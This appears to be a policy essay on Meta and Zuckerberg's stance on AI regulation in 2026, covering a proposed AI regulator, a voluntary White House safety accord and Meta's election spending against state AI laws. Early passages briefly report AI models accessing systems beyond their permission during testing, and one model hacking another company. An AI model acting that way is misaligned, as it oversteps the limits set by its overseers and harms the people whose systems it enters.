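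Critics overstate what a month of review before release would achieve. The Next Web says recent disclosures that American models had accessed systems they should not have are the kind of risk a reviewer would exist to catch. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these as incidents during testing. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent them, so they are a better argument for supervising how companies train and test models.

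### Balance of power as the basis of safety

Zuckerberg argues that wide release is safe because competing interests check each other, which he sees as what protects people in a democracy. People want different things, he says, so no single superintelligence could serve them all, however carefully a company designed it. He therefore wants as many people as possible to have a powerful AI that pursues their own goals. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win unjustly, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He told Axios that he is "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks that others discuss.

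The comparison with lawyers works because a court has rules, a judge and two sides who take turns. It is harder to apply to cybersecurity. Zuckerberg expects defenders to win there because they will have more computing power and sometimes better models, which seems plausible for a large bank but less so for a small hospital with old software. The comparison is even harder to apply to biology, because having the same model as an attacker doesn't make anyone immune to a pathogen.

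Zuckerberg's argument is weaker on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He accepts that such a system might become 100 times as efficient and so outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes keeping "the significant majority" of computing power working for people's own goals. But if people direct 90 units of computing power and the self-improving system has 10, a hundredfold gain would let its 10 units do the work of 1,000. His proposal works only if the gain quickly reaches everyone's machines.

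Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, attacked the essay on similar grounds. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" when its own model had recently hacked another company. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed. Lane's objection is hard to answer, because billions of personal agents running on one company's servers would spread the use of AI widely but leave that company with a great deal of power.

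### The proposed regulator

By the time of the essay, the administration was considering something more formal than the June order. In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. More than 3,000 firms fund it and have representatives on its board, and it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

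Under Hassabis's plan, as Kahn describes it, the leading AI companies would pay for the new body, and its board would also include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as "frontier" and test them for safety and security, working with government agencies where national security was involved. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

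Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was considering such a regulator. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a clear route from voluntary to mandatory testing. Other critics doubted that FINRA was a good model. A consultancy found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. FINRA also has little to do with approving new investment products, which is roughly the job the AI body would have.

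Zuckerberg does not mention the plan in the essay, but he and Trump spoke about it by telephone in the week of 17 August. The Next Web relays Politico's report, which cites two unnamed people whose accounts differ. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the proposal. The other person said that Trump placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his mind but asked only that anyone appointed to the body share Trump's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment.

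The two accounts may describe the same conversation, since an official who wanted the regulator could easily take worries about its staff as opposition to the regulator itself. Worries about staff alone would still matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that such a body would succeed or fail on its design, and few design choices matter more than who runs it.

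Sacks had meanwhile proposed a lighter system modelled on the film industry's voluntary age ratings. He had seen merit in Hassabis's idea in July, but he also called the planned regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order to create the body circulated inside the administration and then stalled. Zuckerberg may have contributed to the delay, as may Sacks. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have created the regulator.

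### The call for a slowdown

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a three-step safety plan that included a slowdown coordinated between companies and countries. Altman and Musk supported him. Zuckerberg replied on X that every laboratory already had "the responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than it safely could. He also wrote that companies faced "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

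He also argued that people won't use agents that work against them, so any lab that neglects alignment (making a system do what people want) will fall behind. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he also wanted a larger and more varied group of outside evaluators.

These incentives are real, but they work best for harms that customers notice and courts can put a dollar value on. Kitson mentions a multibillion-dollar settlement in August over claims that Meta had deliberately made Facebook and Instagram addictive to children. If those claims were right, billions of people happily adopted a product that was bad for some of them, and Meta faced liability only years later. The damages from a large enough disaster might never be paid, because no company would have enough money.

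The best argument against Zuckerberg's position, however, is in his own essay. He wrote that any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improving AI "will inherently fall behind". A coordinated slowdown is supposed to solve this problem: each company may want to be careful, but a company that is careful alone will fall behind. Meta's delay of one product is weak evidence against this, since Meta was behind its main rivals and had less of a lead to lose. Zuckerberg could fairly answer that nobody knows how to verify a slowdown, least of all in China. But he relied instead on incentives that, by his own account, discourage companies from slowing down.

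### The White House accord

On 29 September Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to Zuckerberg. According to unnamed sources, he developed the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and then circulated a draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people confirmed his leading role to Politico, though two of them said Huang and officials had helped shape the text.

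The signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all of it. The committee closely resembles the arrangement that Zuckerberg had announced for Meta in August and recommended to the industry, which makes the reports of his authorship more believable.

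Unlike Hassabis's plan, the accord has no common testing body and no waiting period before release. It carries no penalties, and companies need not publish the audits (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026). Each company mostly polices itself, although Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The text allows that its measures may eventually become law, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

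After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the signatories. Each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

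## Meta's election spending over state AI laws

### Why the states mattered

The White House accord was voluntary, like most of what the federal government had asked of AI companies, but states were passing binding laws. Only Congress could override all of them, and it came closest to doing so in the summer of 2025. The House had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon wanted the ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

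Republican leaders tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill that December. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funds, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework urging it to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", The Texas Tribune reported. CNBC reported, in an article reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to override state laws. They still have not succeeded as of early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January.

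The states kept legislating in the meantime. Meta counted 1,100 state proposals on technology policy in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. Route Fifty (2026) reported that legislators in California alone were considering more than 50 bills to regulate AI.

### The laws Meta objected to

Meta made its clearest objection to a state AI bill in 2024, before it had any of these election committees. California's legislature passed SB 1047 that year, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic dangers, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut them down. In a June letter to the bill's sponsor, Meta said the bill would endanger open-source models, relied on standards that did not exist and would fragment regulation. Its concern about open-source models was fair because the bill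 would have made the original developer responsible for some versions that other people had modified, although an amendment limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Its successor, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty and mainly requires disclosure. TechCrunch reported that Meta lobbied against this bill too. But after Newsom signed it, a Meta spokesman called it a positive step.

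Some of the other proposals at stake had little to do with AI models, so not all of Meta's spending on state elections should be counted as spending on AI policy. Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, lists three such proposals in Illinois: a tax on social media platforms, a two-year halt to tax incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms that interact with minors. A platform tax would hurt Meta's advertising business whether or not the company trained AI models. In Texas, where Meta owns data centres, the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for 2027.

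### The committees and their money

California limits what an individual can give a legislative candidate to $5,900 per election. Outside groups that don't coordinate with the candidate's campaign have no such limit (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*). Meta mostly used such groups, often called super PACs.

In July 2025, the month of the Senate vote, Meta transferred $20 million to a new committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Meta announced the committee in August, with its own policy executives in charge, and said the committee would support candidates of either party who favoured lighter AI rules.

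On 23 September Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project for state races across the country. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, run the project, which also backs candidates of both parties. Meta lists two more committees on its political activity page. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans and has worked in Texas, while Making Our Tomorrow supported Democrats in Illinois. The Texas Tribune found that a Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on the Texas primaries, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

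Early in 2026, the New York Times put Meta's election spending at $65 million, of which $45 million had gone to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California committee. Those two sums add up to the total, so the money for Texas and Illinois presumably came from the $45 million.

Meta has since taken back much of this money. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, relays a later New York Times report that the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in July and August and the California committee returned $3 million in August, leaving $40 million. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. It is odd for a committee to return almost half its money just before a general election. Nobody outside the company can tell why, but perhaps Meta had found too few races worth entering or had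 decided that its support was doing candidates more harm than good.

The $40 million figure may also be too low. Meta and Google provided most of the money for another group, California Leads, which spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats for the legislature, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). California Leads is not one of the four committees on Meta's page, and it isn't clear whether Meta's share passed through one of them or was in addition to the $40 million.

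### Zuckerberg's part in it

Zuckerberg does not appear to have commented publicly on this spending or on any particular state AI law. The closest he has come is his 2019 op-ed, which complained about uneven state privacy rules. The arguments against state AI laws have therefore come from Meta, though news outlets often name him in their headlines.

Meta states that its head of global policy oversees its contributions and that executives' personal political preferences do not influence them. The one personal link is Baker, who now runs Meta's largest committee. Quartz, citing the New York Times, reports that Zuckerberg hired him before the 2024 election to improve his own relations with Republicans. Zuckerberg probably knew about the $65 million campaign, and he could have stopped it because he controls the company. But none of this shows that he chose the candidates or the states.

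### One race from payment to result

California's Assembly District 67 covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In the state's primaries, the two candidates with the most votes go on to the general election, whatever their party. In April 2026 Ada Briceño, a labour leader and former hotel worker, expected to advance. She had the endorsement of the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders, and internal polling put her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Cerritos city council member Mark Pulido.

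Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, or about $170,000 a day. Wolffe reports that most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000. Two local card rooms (gambling businesses) spent $500,000 supporting Briceño. Pulido got through the primary and won the seat in November. Briceño has no doubt that the money spent against her got him through the primary.

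She may well be right, since the money arrived late, was very large for a state legislative seat, and coincided with a reversal in the race. But a losing candidate is not a neutral judge, internal polls tend to favor the campaigns that release them, and Meta was one of several large donors. The others had their own reasons to prefer Pulido, and Airbnb's probably had little to do with AI.

It isn't clear whether the advertisements in this race mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements from AI-funded groups in Texas congressional races did not, and cited polls in which most voters were sceptical of the technology. Meta had the same reason to avoid the subject. If the advertisements didn't mention AI, Pulido's victory isn't evidence of what voters in the district think of AI laws.

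### How the candidates did

Pulido was one of at least nine business-backed Democrats who won seats in California's legislature in November. Almost all the candidates favoured by the new tech-funded groups won their races. California Leads and Grow California, a similar group funded mainly by Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, accounted for 30% of all outside spending on legislative races. Meta's California committee also spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

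Five months earlier, KQED had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the primaries, reporting that most Silicon Valley-backed candidates had fallen short, though some super PACs had notable successes. The two accounts are compatible because KQED covered races at every level of the ballot and every kind of tech donor, whereas Wolffe concentrates on the legislature, and because a list of November's winners leaves out anyone who lost in June.

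Meta did badly in Illinois. Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four Democratic primaries for the state House in March 2026, and only one of the candidates it backed won, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Paul Kendrick won in Chicago, but Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and Jaime Andrade, a sitting House member, lost. A committee funded by two sports-betting companies had also backed the three losing candidates.

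Meta's support became a campaign issue in Braun's district. The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from “MAGA billionaire” Zuckerberg* reports that his opponent, Demi Palecek, attacked him over money from Making Our Tomorrow and from gambling interests. Palecek won the nomination (Windy City Times, 2026). One race can't show that the attack worked, but it does show that opponents can use Meta's help against a candidate.

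### What a win can show

A tally of wins and losses is poor evidence of what the money achieved, because political committees choose their races. A committee can build an excellent record by backing only safe candidates, without changing any results. It may also lose half of the close races it enters and still have decided several. Measuring the effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without the money. The Pulido race offers better evidence than most because there was polling from before the spending began.

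Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee Meta their vote. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups look for "kindred spirits" who already agree with them, and that new members may have little influence. He was talking about Congress, but the same is true of a state legislature. Rallies notes that several of the Illinois candidates Meta supported had publicly favoured stricter rules on social media and data centres, so Meta might not have got what it wanted even if all four had won.

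The spending could influence politicians even when the candidate it supports loses. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, speaking about Congress, said that politicians who see an industry spend heavily "may be afraid of making them angry". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds that the presence of a super PAC can determine who is able to run a serious campaign. Both effects are plausible but very hard to measure. For example, a legislator who drops a bill because of what happened to Briceño will probably not disclose the reason.

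Critics in California describe the spending as an attempt to buy the legislature, while the industry says it is speaking up for itself like any other interest group. The industry is right that unions and gambling companies do the same, but the scale has changed. Johnson and Kimelman calculate that tech interests provided at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races. Total spending on those races had passed $128 million by late October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022.

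### The argument over a patchwork

Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, justified the American Technology Excellence Project by saying that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American innovation and investment. The company also said badly drafted state laws could hurt the country in its competition with China.

The argument is strong because states can define an advanced model differently, set different deadlines for reporting accidents and require different tests. If developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislature sets policy for people in other states, who didn't elect it. Open weights make this worse for Meta, because it can't keep a published model out of a particular state.

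But Meta's figure of 1,100 counts proposals, and most bills never become law. States adopted only about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. States also copy one another. Before New York's AI safety law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to soften its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's. Companies must still follow both laws, but if the duties are nearly the same, the extra cost is small.

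Defenders of state laws also argue that states can act faster than a gridlocked Congress and adapt the rules to local needs. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating a federal safety standard, while the White House framework calls for a "minimally burdensome" one. Brad Carson of Public First Action, an AI safety group that has received $20 million from Anthropic and has fought preemption, told CNBC that a "comprehensive federal approach" would be natural. So he and Meta could both accept a single national law, but they would probably disagree about how strict it should be.

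Meta's conduct suggests that it objects more to strict state laws than to differences among them. Electing friendly legislators in California, Texas and Illinois may produce fewer or milder laws, but it would not make them uniform. Meta also supports state laws that would require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app, which would put much of the work on Apple and Google. It praised the first such law, which Utah passed in 2025.
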